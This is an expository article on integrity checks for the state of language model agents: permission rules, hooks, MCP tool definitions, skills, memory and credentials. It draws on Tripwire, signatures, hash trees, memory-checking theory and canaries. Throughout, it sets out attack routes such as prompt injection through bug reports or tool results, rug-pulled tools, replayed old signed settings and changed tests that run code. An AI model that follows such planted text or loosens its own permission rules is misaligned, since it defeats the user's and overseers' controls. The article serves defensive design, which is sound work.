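# Integrity checks on the permissions, tools and configuration of language model agents

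## What state does an agent keep, and who can write to it?

An integrity check tests whether data is still what an authorised party approved. Engineers have long run such checks on software updates, payment messages and system files, but their use on language model agents is newer. An agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools and act on the results. For example, it may search a company's files, edit a program, run it and report a bug as fixed. What an agent is allowed to do, and how it does it, depends on data stored earlier, such as a file of permission rules, the description of each tool, a record that the user once approved a server, or notes from last week's session. This data is called agent state. Anyone who can alter it can change the agent's behaviour without touching the model, and the change lasts until someone notices it.

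### The model, the harness and the tools

A language model on its own only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, turns some of that text into action. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient case because its maker documents it in detail. Anthropic counts file access, command execution, permission checks, the loading of memory and the loop itself among the harness's jobs. A course page from the University of Virginia reduces the loop to a few lines of code, and with the permission check added it runs as follows:

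1. The harness assembles an input from the user's request, the conversation so far, any standing instructions and the list of available tools.
2. The model replies. The reply may contain a tool call, which names a tool and gives its parameters.
3. The harness compares the call with its permission rules, then carries it out, refuses it or asks the user.
4. The harness appends the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

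Fixing failing tests can take an agent many rounds. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. A new session starts without the previous session's conversation. Information carries over only if the harness or the agent stored it and the harness later puts it back into the model's input.

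The harness alone performs the permission check in the third step. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, instructions in a prompt or a project file shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the program allows. An allow rule lets a tool run without confirmation, an ask rule makes the harness stop for confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the tool. According to Anthropic, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe a further layer beneath these rules, a sandbox in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach, even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

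An attacker therefore can't get a forbidden command to run by persuading the model that it is allowed, but can by changing the file that holds the rules. An attacker can also misuse the permissions an agent already has, without changing any file. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe an agent as something that proposes actions which a host system permits or denies, under permissions that stay fixed even though the agent's inputs may be corrupt. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Shi, Du and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever break a given set of permissions, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which is impossible. The proof doesn't rule out a harness that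 checks each call against its rules as the call arrives, because that check requires no prediction. The email case is harder to prevent, because the same rule allows both uses.

### An example agent

Suppose a coding agent runs on a developer's laptop. Its harness reads a settings file in the project folder, which requires it to ask the developer before running any command except the test command. The harness also connects to one tool server, which the supplier of the team's ticket system runs on its own machines. The server's tools read and answer bug reports, and the agent finds and calls them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools on separate servers. The developer approved this server once, and the harness recorded the approval in a file in the developer's home folder. A memory file in the same folder holds the agent's notes to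 itself, for instance that the project's database tests are slow.

The layout closely follows Claude Code, and Anthropic gives the test command as a typical one to allow without asking. In one respect the example is stricter than recent versions of Claude Code, which start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, so that the user is asked for approval less often.

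### The kinds of agent state

Most agents keep more than these four items. The table gives the usual places; products differ in the details.

| Kind of state | Where it usually lives | Who changes it legitimately | What an attacker gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and permission rules | Project folder, home folder, or a system folder under the employer's control | User, project maintainers, IT staff | Commands run without a question |
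| Hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at a set event) | The same settings files, or a plug-in | The same people, and plug-in authors | Code runs without any decision by the model |
| List of tool servers | Project folder or home folder | User, project maintainers | A different server answers under a familiar name |
| Tool definitions (name, description and parameter format of each tool) | On the tool server, which sends them when the harness connects | Operator of the server | The model reads the attacker's text as guidance on using the tool |
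| Skills and plug-ins (installable packages of instructions, scripts or tool settings) | Home folder or project folder, copied from a marketplace or repository | Their authors, through updates; the user | New instructions and scripts run under an old approval |
| Stored approvals | Home folder | Harness, after the user agrees | An unapproved tool or folder passes as approved |
| Credentials | Home folder, environment variables, the system's credential store | User, login procedures, administrators | The agent works through an account of the attacker's choosing; a copied credential opens the user's own |
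| Standing instructions and memory | Project folder and home folder | User, project maintainers, the agent itself | Influence over every later session |
| Conversation history | Home folder | Harness | A false record of what the user asked or a tool returned |

Anthropic's Claude Code has separate settings for the whole organisation, for one user, for a shared project and for one user's copy of a project. Organisation settings override all others, and project settings override the user's own, but Claude Code combines the permission rules from all the files. One file in the home folder holds the login session, the user's tool servers, the tools allowed in each project and the decisions to trust a folder. The harness reloads its settings files when they change, so an edit to the permissions or hooks takes effect during a running session. The session history is just as exposed, because the harness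 writes each message and tool result to a plain text file in the home folder so that the user can resume an old session. At the start of each session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory file, whichever limit comes first.

Tool definitions are an exception because the originals are stored on someone else's computer. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes how a host application, such as a coding agent, runs a client for each server. The server registers its tools when the client connects, and the model picks a tool by its description, which is free text that the protocol does not validate. The server's operator can change what the agent does by editing one sentence of that description, without changing any file on the developer's laptop.

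*MCP-38* lists 38 threats in five groups: manipulated tool descriptions, prompt injection, identity and supply chain, access control, and data theft or waste of resources. Shen and colleagues included a threat only if they found evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in the field. Several entries concern stored state, including credential theft and the "rug pull", in which a server changes its tools after the user has approved them. A separate entry covers missing integrity verification, because MCP gives a client no way to check that a tool's definition or code is unchanged since approval. This entry describes a missing defence that permits the rug pull, so the 38 entries are not 38 independent attacks.

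Skills raise the same problem on the user's own disk. A skill is a folder with a file of plain-language instructions and, often, scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how its contents reach the model. At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the input. The agent reads the full instructions when the model judges them relevant. If the agent runs a script, the model sees only the output, not the code. The paper sorts the threats into seven categories covering nineteen scenarios, from look-alike names in a marketplace to agents that pass harmful instructions to other agents.

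In their account, consent is the weak point. The user believes they are approving only the actions a skill declares, but installing it grants every action open to the agent, in every later session. The approval also attaches to the skill's identity rather than to a fixed version of its content, so it still applies if the skill's author later rewrites it. In two further scenarios, a skill can change other kinds of state by writing into the agent's memory and instruction files, or into its configuration. Those changes remain after the skill is removed.

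Research on credentials is thin. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on state from earlier sessions. It models each stored item as a record with eight fields: its value, the authority that lets it influence an action, its scope, whether it may change, its provenance, a link to the decisions it affected, its type and a timestamp. According to the survey, most memory systems explicitly represent only the value. Of the 435 works, 269 deal with retrieving state, 72 with authority and 27 with rolling state back.

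They conclude that the literature usually treats credentials as configuration rather than as state with a life cycle. They found almost nothing on retiring an access token once the consent behind it has lapsed, tracing which credential authorized which effect, or undoing what a tool did under an authority that has since ended. Suppose the example agent holds a token for the ticket system and the developer moves to another team. The token file has not changed since login, so it passes a check for changes even though the right to use the token has ended.

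The verdict concerns research papers, and many commercial services issue tokens that expire within hours. Ding and colleagues cite exceptions, among them a protocol under which a subordinate agent loses its authority soon after its parent stops signalling, and a broker that uses a secret for the agent without handing it over. They call their counts scoping estimates, and the proportions depend a good deal on which subjects are searched. Fifteen extra rounds of searching, aimed at subjects such as authority and rollback, raised the share of works on governance from about a sixth to a third, though the gap on credentials remained.

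### Five attackers

Whether a check can protect any of this depends on who is trying to change it. Five attackers cover the cases:

- A content writer can only place text where the agent will read it, such as a bug report, a web page or an email.
- A project writer can change files in the folder or repository the agent works in. A contributor to a shared project is one, and so is the author of a repository that the developer downloads.
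- A supplier controls a tool server, plug-in or package that the agent uses.
- A same-account process is attacker code running with the same operating system rights as the user and the agent.
- A host administrator has full control of the machine on which the agent runs.

The adversary in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* counts as a supplier. Li and colleagues assume this attacker can publish skills, change them after installation and take over the accounts of honest authors, but cannot alter the model, break cryptography or gain more privileged access to the user's machine than an installed skill obtains. They also report a real campaign of this kind, which compromised at least 1,184 skills in one large marketplace in February 2026. A supplier's access depends on where the supplied code runs. The operator of a remote ticket server controls only what the server sends. But a skill's script, or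 a tool server installed on the laptop, usually runs under the developer's account, so its supplier has the access of a same-account process from the first run.

Ding and colleagues list channels instead of attackers. The channels include the owner's instructions, collaborators, outside content, tool servers and administrators. Trust is judged separately for each purpose, so a tool may be trusted to report the weather but not to write a lasting instruction. Two of the channels, the component that summarises old conversations into memory and the agent's own recording of lessons, match none of the five attackers. Neither is an attacker itself, but both can copy an attacker's words into a file that the attacker could not open.

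### From text to files

The content writer would be the weakest of the five if the model could reliably tell instructions from data, but the model receives both as one stretch of text. An attacker can therefore plant text in something the model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions, which is called prompt injection. In the example, an outsider files a bug report that describes a plausible bug and then asks the agent to change a certain file. If the model goes along with it, the harness receives an ordinary tool call from its own agent, and the edit happens with the developer's rights, so the content writer can change project files as a project writer could, without having access to the project.

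Shen and colleagues describe an incident from early 2025 in which malicious files in public code repositories led an assistant to take data out of private ones. An attacker can make an agent write to a file in the same way. Ding and colleagues cite research on injected text that survives in memories, files and lists of tools after the attacker's session has ended, and by then cleaning the current prompt no longer helps.

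A harness can require the user's approval before an agent writes to a file. One Claude Code mode edits project files without approval, but it still does not automatically approve writes to certain protected paths. The exceptions are the mode that bypasses permission checks and planning sessions from which the user could switch to that mode. This protection depends on the user reading each request before approving it, and Shen and colleagues list approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes to frequent requests, as a separate threat.

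The five names describe where an attacker starts, and the example agent's one exemption gives them another way to gain access. The rules let the agent run tests without asking, and tests are programs stored in the project folder. A project writer can change a test and wait for the agent to run it, which runs the attacker's code under the developer's account. A sandbox can limit what that code reaches. Without one, the code has wide access. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns its staff that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so a shell command can reach authentication keys and protected data.

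The next table shows what each attacker can change in the example. "Through the agent" means the attacker can make the change only if the model follows planted text and the harness allows the resulting call. This is likely in some set-ups and rare in others.

| Attacker | Settings file (project folder) | Ticket tool definitions (supplier's server) | Stored approval (home folder) | Memory file (home folder) |
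|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writer | Through the agent | No | Through the agent | Through the agent, which writes this file routinely |
| Project writer | Yes | No | Through the agent or a changed test | Through the agent or a changed test |
| Supplier of the ticket server | Through the agent, by way of tool results | Yes | Through the agent | Through the agent |
| Same-account process | Yes | Not at the source, but it can point the harness to another server | Yes | Yes |
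| Host administrator | Yes | Not at the source, but it can alter what the harness receives | Yes | Yes |

The first column would change if the developer's employer took control of the permission rules. Anthropic lets organisations place settings in a system folder, where changes normally need administrator rights, and one of those settings makes the harness ignore permission rules from every other file. Neither a project writer nor a same-account process could then change the rules that apply, although a same-account process can already run commands as the developer and has little need of the agent's permission to do so.

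## What does an integrity check need in order to work?

Moving settings into a system folder stops most attackers from writing to them. Much of an agent's state cannot move there, because the user, the project's maintainers or the agent itself have to change it during ordinary work. An integrity check leaves such data where it is and tests it before the harness relies on it. The program that does this, the checker, needs a reference value to compare the data with. This can be a full copy of the approved data, a short value computed from it, or a signature that the checker tests with a key.

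### Hashes, keyed hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line settings file or a whole disk. Anyone can compute the hash, and the same input always gives the same result. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same hash as a given file. So if the hash of today's settings file matches the one a maintainer recorded when approving it, the content is the same for all practical purposes. The match doesn't show who wrote the file or who recorded the hash.

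Ordinary checksums, designed to catch accidents such as faulty disks, are much easier to defeat. Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, tested this on a Unix login program. A workstation of the time needed 0.42 seconds to find a modified program with the same length and the same 16-bit checksum, and four hours for a 32-bit checksum. A blind search takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts for a value of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the work. Kim and Spafford also searched for a match to a 128-bit hash on 130 workstations for several weeks and found none.

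A hash's design matters as well as its length. MD5 was one of the 128-bit hashes of that period, and researchers later learned to construct two files with the same MD5 hash. This helps an attacker who writes both files. For example, a supplier could submit a harmless plug-in for approval and later replace it with a harmful one that has the same hash. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

A message authentication code is a short tag stored with the data, most commonly a hash computed from the data and a secret key. Someone without the key cannot compute the right tag for a new file. The checker needs the key too. *Message Authentication Codes*, a reference page from NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the originator and the intended receivers must first share it. Any program that can check a tag can therefore also forge one, so a valid tag shows that some holder of the key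 computed it over exactly these bytes, but not which holder.

Digital signatures remove that weakness by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and publishes a public key, which can only verify them. Chen, Moody and colleagues add in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* that a recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, which a shared key does not allow. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed these bytes and that nobody has changed them since. The signer may still have signed something harmful without reading it, or someone may have stolen the private key.

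A signature can still be valid after the signer has issued a newer version of a file, because a public key verifies every version its owner has signed, whereas a hash stored in a protected place matches only one. An attacker can therefore replay an old version by restoring earlier data that still carries a valid signature. To detect this, the check must also test freshness, meaning whether the data is the latest approved version.

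### Tripwire and its reference database

Kim and Spafford wrote Tripwire at Purdue University in 1992, after a series of Internet break-ins had forced administrators to search for the files that intruders had altered. Administrators already kept checklists of file sizes, owners and modification times, but an intruder with full rights could change a file without changing any of these, so Tripwire added hashes. The administrator lists the files to watch, and the program records each file's attributes and hashes in a database. On later runs, typically once a day, it recomputes these values and reports every file that has been added, deleted or changed.

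The design depends on the database, because an intruder who can change it "can subvert the entire integrity checking scheme", as Kim and Spafford wrote. They considered a paper printout, which is out of a remote intruder's reach but can't be used by a program. An ordinary file allows automatic checks but leaves the database open to changes. They recommended read-only media, such as a write-protected disk, or a separate server with strictly controlled logins. Tripwire left the database unencrypted and readable by everyone because its contents would not help an intruder defeat the check. This meant nobody had to type in a key for the nightly run.

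To update the protected database, the administrator has to make it writable for a moment, and an intruder could then add false entries. Kim and Spafford advised locking all other users out of the machine during updates. They held back Tripwire's update function for several months of testing, because they feared that easy updates would make administrators careless about where they stored the database (Kim and Spafford, 1994, *Experiences with Tripwire*). But files changed for many unforeseen reasons, and administrators named the update function among the tool's most important features.

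Kim and Spafford estimated that several thousand sites were using Tripwire by early 1994. They knew of at least seven cases in which it had alerted an administrator to an intruder's changes, and dozens in which it had revealed changes that a colleague had made without announcing them. These cases come from user reports, which don't count the intrusions that Tripwire missed. Tripwire can miss an intrusion if an administrator builds its database on a machine that an intruder has already altered, because the altered files become the approved ones. Kim and Spafford recommended building the database on a fresh installation from the vendor's media, but most administrators used a machine they believed was clean, which at one site turned out to be the first one attacked.

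### Six requirements

Tripwire's design already contains most of what a check on agent state needs. A check passes when a checker, using a reference value and perhaps a key, accepts the data in front of it. The pass shows that the agent is running on approved state only under the following conditions:

1. The attacker cannot alter the reference value. Otherwise they change the data and the reference together, and the two still match. For signatures this applies to the public key, since a checker that holds the attacker's public key will accept the attacker's signatures.
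2. The attacker cannot obtain a key that makes valid tags or signatures. Kim and Spafford criticised a rival program, ATP, on this ground. ATP encrypted its database, so someone had to enter the key by hand at each run or else store it in the file system, which in their judgement compromised the whole program.
3. The attacker cannot alter the checker or put another program in its place. Kim and Spafford told administrators to copy the Tripwire program itself to read-only media and to make sure that the protected copy was the one they ran. They also avoided calling standard system utilities to compare files, because an intruder might have replaced those.
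4. The check covers everything that affects behaviour.
5. The data is fresh.
6. The bytes that the checker reads are the bytes that the harness then uses, with no chance for anyone to change them in between.

The fourth condition is easy to underestimate. Early versions of Tripwire did not check the target of a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), so an intruder could redirect the link and leave the original file untouched. Agents have more such openings because permission rules and hooks can be spread across several files. If the harness checks only the settings file in the project folder, an attacker who can write to the home folder can add a hook there, and the harness will run it even though the checked file is unchanged. A complete check has to include the list of files that the harness reads, so that an added file counts as a change.

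An integrity check also has to cover what the data is for. Suppose a company signs the settings files of all its projects with one key, and one project allows every command because it runs on an isolated test machine. An attacker could copy that project's file and signature into the developer's folder, and the signature would still be valid because the company did sign that file. To prevent this, the signed data has to name the project it belongs to, and the harness has to check that name against the project it is running in.

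A check can also cover too much. Logs change all the time, and Kim and Spafford warned that an administrator who receives thousands of harmless reports will overlook the one that matters. Tripwire therefore lets the administrator choose which attributes to ignore for each file. An intruder could hide changes to a file by adding it to the ignore list, so during a check Tripwire reads these choices from the protected database, not from the editable configuration file. An agent's harness faces the same problem with conversation history, which grows with every message. It can reasonably require old entries to stay the same while allowing new ones at the end.

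### One settings file under four designs

The example agent's settings file, in the project folder, lets the agent run only the test command without the developer's approval. Suppose that in April the maintainers let it run all commands without approval, because a large migration needed hundreds of them, and that in May they restored the approval requirement. The repository's history still contains the April file. An attacker succeeds if the harness accepts settings that the maintainers do not currently approve, such as those in the April file.

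We also assume that the harness program is in a system folder that only an administrator can change, that it checks the settings each time it loads them, and that it refuses to start if the check fails or the reference value is missing. Without the last rule, an attacker could defeat most of these designs by deleting the tag or signature.

#### A plain hash in the same folder

The maintainers store the SHA-256 hash of the settings in a separate file next to the settings file. The harness recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. This detects changes caused by disk damage or careless editing, but anyone with write access to the project can change the settings, compute the new hash and save both files.

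Even a content writer can do this if the agent follows planted text and the harness lets the agent write to the folder. The attacker chooses every byte of the new settings file, so they can compute its hash in advance and put both the file and the hash in the bug report. The agent then only has to save the two pieces of text. The supplier of the ticket server can do the same through the results its tools return.

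#### A keyed hash whose key the user's account can read

Now the maintainers compute a tag with a secret key and store the tag beside the settings. Each developer's harness needs the key to check the tag, so each developer has a copy in their home folder. An outside contributor has no copy, so they can't compute a tag for new settings.

The contributor can get around this in two ways. They can change a test so that it reads the key when the agent runs it, unless a sandbox prevents this. Or they can restore the April settings together with the April tag, which doesn't require the key. A colleague on the team already has the key, and any process under the same account can get it by reading the home folder. The keyed hash mainly stops attackers who can write to the project but cannot run code on a developer's laptop, and even they can still restore old settings with the matching tag.

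#### A signature made elsewhere

In the third arrangement, a maintainer signs the settings on a separate computer that never runs an agent, and the private key stays on that computer. The harness has only the public key, which is stored with it in the system folder. A process running under the same account can read the public key but cannot use it to produce a signature.

The host administrator is now the only attacker who can get invented settings past the check. The April file still passes, however, because the maintainers signed it. A project writer can copy the file and its signature from the repository's history into the folder, and the harness will accept both. For a content writer, this may be easier than planting new settings, because a bug report that asks the agent to go back to the April configuration looks like a normal request. The danger grows with time, because every loose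 or faulty version the maintainers ever signed remains usable.

#### The same signature plus a version counter

To close this gap, the maintainers number each version and include the number in the signed bytes. They keep the current version number on a server that only they can write to. The harness accepts a settings file only if its signature is valid and its version number matches the one on the server. If April was version 6 and May was version 7, the harness now rejects the April file, and an attacker cannot relabel it as version 7 without making the signature invalid.

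An attacker could also record the server's answer "6" in April and replay it in May. The server can prevent this by signing each answer together with a random number that the harness has just sent. If the harness accepts any signed version while offline, a same-account process can block the connection and use the April file, but if it accepts none, the developer cannot work offline. A counter on the laptop, in storage that the developer's account cannot write to, allows offline work with less protection. The harness can use it to reject versions older than the newest one the laptop has received, but this does not detect whether a newer one exists.

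The table collects the outcomes, with "through the agent" used as before.

| Attacker | Plain hash in the same folder | Keyed hash, readable key | Signature made elsewhere | Signature and version counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writer | Wins through the agent, with new settings and a matching hash | Wins through the agent, by restoring old settings and their tag | Wins through the agent, by restoring old signed settings | Fails |
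| Project writer | Wins by changing both files | Wins by restoring an old version, or by reading the key through a changed test | Wins by restoring an old version | Fails |
| Supplier of the ticket server | Wins through the agent, by way of tool results | Wins through the agent, by restoring an old version | Wins through the agent, by restoring an old version | Fails |
| Same-account process | Wins by changing both files | Wins by reading the key | Wins by restoring an old version | Fails against this harness, but can make the developer start a different program |
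| Host administrator | Wins | Wins | Wins by replacing the public key | Wins by replacing the harness |

The entry for the same-account process in the last column follows from the requirement about the checker. The process can't change the harness in the system folder, but it can change the shortcut the developer uses to start the harness, and the shortcut may then open a copy of the harness that lacks the check. The host administrator can replace anything on the laptop, though separate hardware can keep a key or counter out of their reach.

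"Fails" here means only that the project writer can't loosen the permission rules. The approved rules still exempt the test command, so a changed test still runs. Anyone who can write to the folder can also put in a bad file to make the check fail, which stops the developer's work until someone restores the right version.

A plain hash would work as well as the signature and counter if the maintainers kept it on their server instead of in the project folder. The server would hold the hash of the May file, so the April file would not match. Tripwire uses this arrangement. The signature has an advantage when many laptops hold many files, because the server has to protect only a counter value for each file, and anyone can store and copy the signed files.

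### A small trusted memory for a large untrusted one

One counter is enough for one settings file, but an agent's memory may contain thousands of entries that change separately. Keeping a trusted hash or counter for each would require trusted storage that grows with the number of entries. Hash chains and hash trees avoid this by condensing all the entries into a single hash.

A hash chain suits records that only grow, such as a conversation history. The harness hashes each new entry together with the previous hash, so hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The last hash depends on every entry and on their order. If the harness stores it in a trusted place, nobody can change, remove or reorder an earlier message without causing a mismatch. If the last hash is stored beside the history, an attacker can rewrite a message and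 recompute the later hashes, or cut off the last twenty messages and present the preceding hash as the latest. Checking a single entry is also slow. To check the first of 1,024 messages, the harness has to work through all the others.

A hash tree lets a harness check a single entry with little computation. For a memory store with 1,024 entries, the harness hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 512 new hashes. Each further round halves the number, and after ten rounds a single hash remains, called the root. Only the root, at 32 bytes, needs trusted storage. The entries and the other hashes (about 64 kilobytes of hashes) can be stored where an attacker can write.

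To read one entry, the harness proceeds as follows:

1. It fetches the entry and ten sibling hashes, one for each level of the tree. A sibling is the other half of the pair at that level.
2. It hashes the entry, joins the result with the first sibling and hashes again, and continues upwards through all ten levels.
3. It compares the final result with the trusted root.

In a hash tree of about a thousand entries, the proof for each entry contains ten sibling hashes of 32 bytes, or 320 bytes in total. An attacker who changes the entry would have to break the hash function to find sibling values that still lead to the same root. Proof size grows slowly with the size of the store, so about a million entries need only twenty siblings, or 640 bytes. Keeping a separate trusted hash for every entry would take 32 kilobytes of trusted storage for the smaller store and 32 megabytes for the larger one.

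When an entry changes, the harness verifies the old one, then recomputes the ten hashes above it and replaces the root. If an attacker later puts back the old entry with its old siblings, they hash to the old root, and the comparison fails. A tag on each entry, computed with a secret key, would be simpler and need no siblings, but the old entry with its old tag would still pass. Dwork, Naor and colleagues, in *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?*, attribute the extra overhead of tree schemes to the need to stop an attacker from swapping current memory for an older version.

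Blum, Evans and colleagues (1991) state the general question mathematically in *Checking the correctness of memories*. A user stores and retrieves data in a large memory that an adversary controls. A checker sits between them, with a small memory that the adversary cannot change, and must detect with high probability any answer that differs from what the user last stored. The paper shows that such checkers exist and proves a lower bound of log n on the size of the checker's memory for data of size n.

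An integrity check needs some reliable memory because an adversary could otherwise replay old data. Suppose the adversary copies everything the checker stores, waits until the user changes an entry, and then puts the copy back. The checker is then in the same state as before the change, so it has to accept the answer that was right then. A fixed secret key does not help, because it stays the same when the data changes. The reliable memory must hold at least a few bits that change with the data and that the adversary cannot restore to earlier values.

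Later work made the bounds more exact. They hold up to constant factors, which the notation Ω ("at least of this order") and O ("at most of this order") expresses:

- The trusted memory needs Ω(log n) bits, as Naor and Rothblum, in *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking*, report the result of Blum and colleagues. If the checker may miss an error with probability ε, the requirement becomes Ω(log n + log 1/ε). For a million bits of data and one chance in a billion, the expression comes to about 50 bits.
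- Against an adversary with limited computing power, Blum and colleagues gave checkers with trusted memory the size of a cryptographic key and O(log n) accesses to the untrusted memory per request. One of the two needs trusted memory that nobody can alter but that anyone may read.
- Against an adversary with unlimited computing power, Naor and Rothblum proved that s × q = Ω(n), where s is the size of the trusted memory and q the number of bits read per check. With a million bits of data and a thousand trusted bits, every check has to read on the order of a thousand bits.
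- No cleverer design makes the logarithmic cost disappear. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, proved that every checker that tests each answer at once needs Ω(log n / log log n) accesses per request, unless its trusted memory is nearly as large as the data. Dwork and colleagues had shown this only for checkers whose pattern of accesses is fixed in advance.

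A designer can still reduce the number of accesses needed for reading by increasing the number needed for writing, or the reverse. Dwork and colleagues constructed checkers in which one operation takes O(log_d n) accesses and the other O(d · log_d n), for any chosen base d. For n = 1,024 entries and d = 32, the two expressions are 2 and 64. An agent that consults its memory at every step and adds to it once a day would benefit from a checker in which reading takes fewer accesses.

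A weaker guarantee requires fewer accesses. An offline checker needs only a constant number per request on average, but it doesn't report whether any answer was wrong until the end of a series of requests. That could suit a nightly audit of an agent's history, but not permission rules, because the agent would already have run the forbidden command by the time the checker raised the alarm.

At these sizes, computing the root takes negligible time for an agent whose harness waits seconds for each reply from the model. Storing the root is harder. A settings file changes a few times a year, so a maintainer can approve each new version by hand. The agent's memory file changes in most sessions, so the harness has to replace the root automatically. If the harness runs under the developer's account, any other process under that account can write wherever the harness can, including to the root. The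 root then has to be kept under a separate account, in a system service or on another machine, and whatever guards it must distinguish the harness's updates from an attacker's.

The theory also assumes that the user's requests are legitimate. A memory checker guarantees that the agent reads back what it last stored. If planted text leads the agent to store a false note, the harness updates the root as for any other entry, and every later check of that note succeeds.

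## Can sentinels detect tampering?

The checks described so far compare the data itself with a trusted reference. A sentinel, also called a canary, is a planted value or probe whose change, absence or unexpected result signals tampering. The checker examines only the sentinel and infers whether the rest of the data is intact. This takes little work and doesn't require an approved copy of the data. The inference is sound only if an attacker can't do damage without disturbing the sentinel. Two older designs, one for a program's memory and one for files on a remote server, show what meeting that condition requires.

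### The stack canary

C programs often set aside a fixed amount of memory for an input, then copy the input in without checking that it fits. Input that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory. The return address, which is where in the code the program continues after the current function finishes, is stored nearby. An attacker can send an input whose last bytes replace the return address, so that the program jumps to the attacker's own code.

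*StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) modifies a compiler so that each function places an extra word, the canary, between its local data and the return address. The function checks the canary just before returning, and the program stops if the word has changed. An overflow writes bytes one after another, so it is hard for it to reach the return address without overwriting the canary. If the canary were always the same, an attacker could include it at the right position in the input, and it would appear unchanged. The program therefore picks random canaries each time it starts.

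Cowan and colleagues tried existing attacks on eight vulnerable programs. Without canaries, every attack gave the attacker a command shell, with full administrator rights in seven cases. All eight attacks failed against the versions with canaries, including two that exploited flaws announced only after the compiler existed. One program's flaw was in a shared library, and the canaries helped only after Cowan and colleagues recompiled the library too.

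Two of the eight successes were accidental. The attacks on the programs SuperProbe and Perl overwrote data other than the return address, and failed because the canaries had shifted the layout of memory. Adjusted versions of both attacks gained administrator rights. In *Re: StackGuard*, a post on the Bugtraq security mailing list, Newsham (1997) had already objected that the design left local variables, global variables and other memory open to overflows.

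StackGuard works because an attacker using an overflow can't skip a byte, and can't read the canary without some other way into the program's memory. Someone with write access to a project has neither limitation when editing a settings file. They can open the file, change one line and leave a marker at the top unchanged. Such a marker would catch only an attacker who replaces the whole file without having seen it, for instance through a bug report that asks the agent to save a complete new version.

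### Hidden sentinel blocks

Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, used sentinels to check files stored on someone else's server. A client wants to know whether an archive still holds a large file intact, without downloading it. The archive could prove this by computing a keyed hash of the file, but it would have to read the whole file for every check, and the client would need a separate stored hash for each one. In a proof of retrievability, the archive reads only a few hundred or thousand blocks. The client prepares the file in four steps:

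1. It adds error-correcting data, which allows it to rebuild the file if a small part is damaged.
2. It encrypts the file, block by block.
3. It adds the sentinels, which are random-looking blocks computed from a secret key.
4. It shuffles all the blocks into an order that also depends on the key.

The archive can't tell a sentinel from an encrypted block of the file. To run a check, the client names the positions of some sentinels and compares the values the archive returns with the correct ones, which the client can compute from the key. The client can use each sentinel only once, because asking for one reveals its position.

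Shuffling prevents a more selective attack. Error correction works on groups of blocks, so an archive operator who knew which blocks formed a group could delete all of them without altering any sentinels. Every check would still pass, but the file could not be repaired.

Juels and Kaliski give two cases to show how sentinels and error correction work together. If the archive flips three random bits, the sentinels will probably miss it, but the error-correcting data repairs the damage. If the archive corrupts 20% of the file, repair will probably fail, but each sentinel has about a one in five chance of exposing the damage, and a check uses hundreds of sentinels.

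In another worked example, a 2-gigabyte file with a million sentinels grows by about 15%, mostly because of the error-correcting data. Each check uses up 1,000 sentinels, so daily checks can run for nearly three years. If the archive has corrupted 0.5% of the blocks, one check detects it at least 71.3% of the time, and the chance that twelve checks all miss it is less than one in a million. The 71.3% bound is cautious because it allows for an archive that returns a damaged block correctly up to three quarters of the time. An archive that always gave wrong answers for those blocks would fail a single check about 99.3% of the time.

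The scheme thus relies on error correction to repair small changes. The prepared file also contains a message authentication code, so the client can check that it has recovered exactly the right bytes. A harness that reads permission rules has no error-correction step, so it applies an edited rule as written.

### The odds of missing every sentinel

Suppose a store has N entries, s of which are sentinels, and someone alters m entries at random. There are C(N, m) ways to choose m entries out of N, and C(N−s, m) of them avoid every sentinel. The probability that the change goes unnoticed is therefore

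P(miss) = C(N−s, m) / C(N, m).

For a store of 1,000 entries with 50 sentinels, this gives the following values.

| Entries altered at random | Chance that no sentinel changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.45% |

Sentinels are therefore good at revealing large-scale damage but poor at revealing a single edit. Adding more hardly helps, because sentinels would have to make up 99% of the store to catch one random change with 99% probability. The 950 genuine entries would then need 94,050 sentinels.

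An attacker usually needs only one edit, such as removing the rule in the example agent's settings file that requires confirmation before a command runs. The attacker chooses that rule deliberately, so even the 95% figure is too low. Someone who can tell the sentinels from the real rules avoids them every time, however many entries they alter.

Hiding sentinels in agent state is difficult because the agent has to use that state. An archive can store encrypted blocks without decrypting them, but a harness must identify which permission rules to apply, and a process running under the same account can identify them in the same way. In a memory file, a false note used as a sentinel would reach the model and might mislead it. The harness could filter out such notes first, but it would need a list of them, which the attacker may be able to read.

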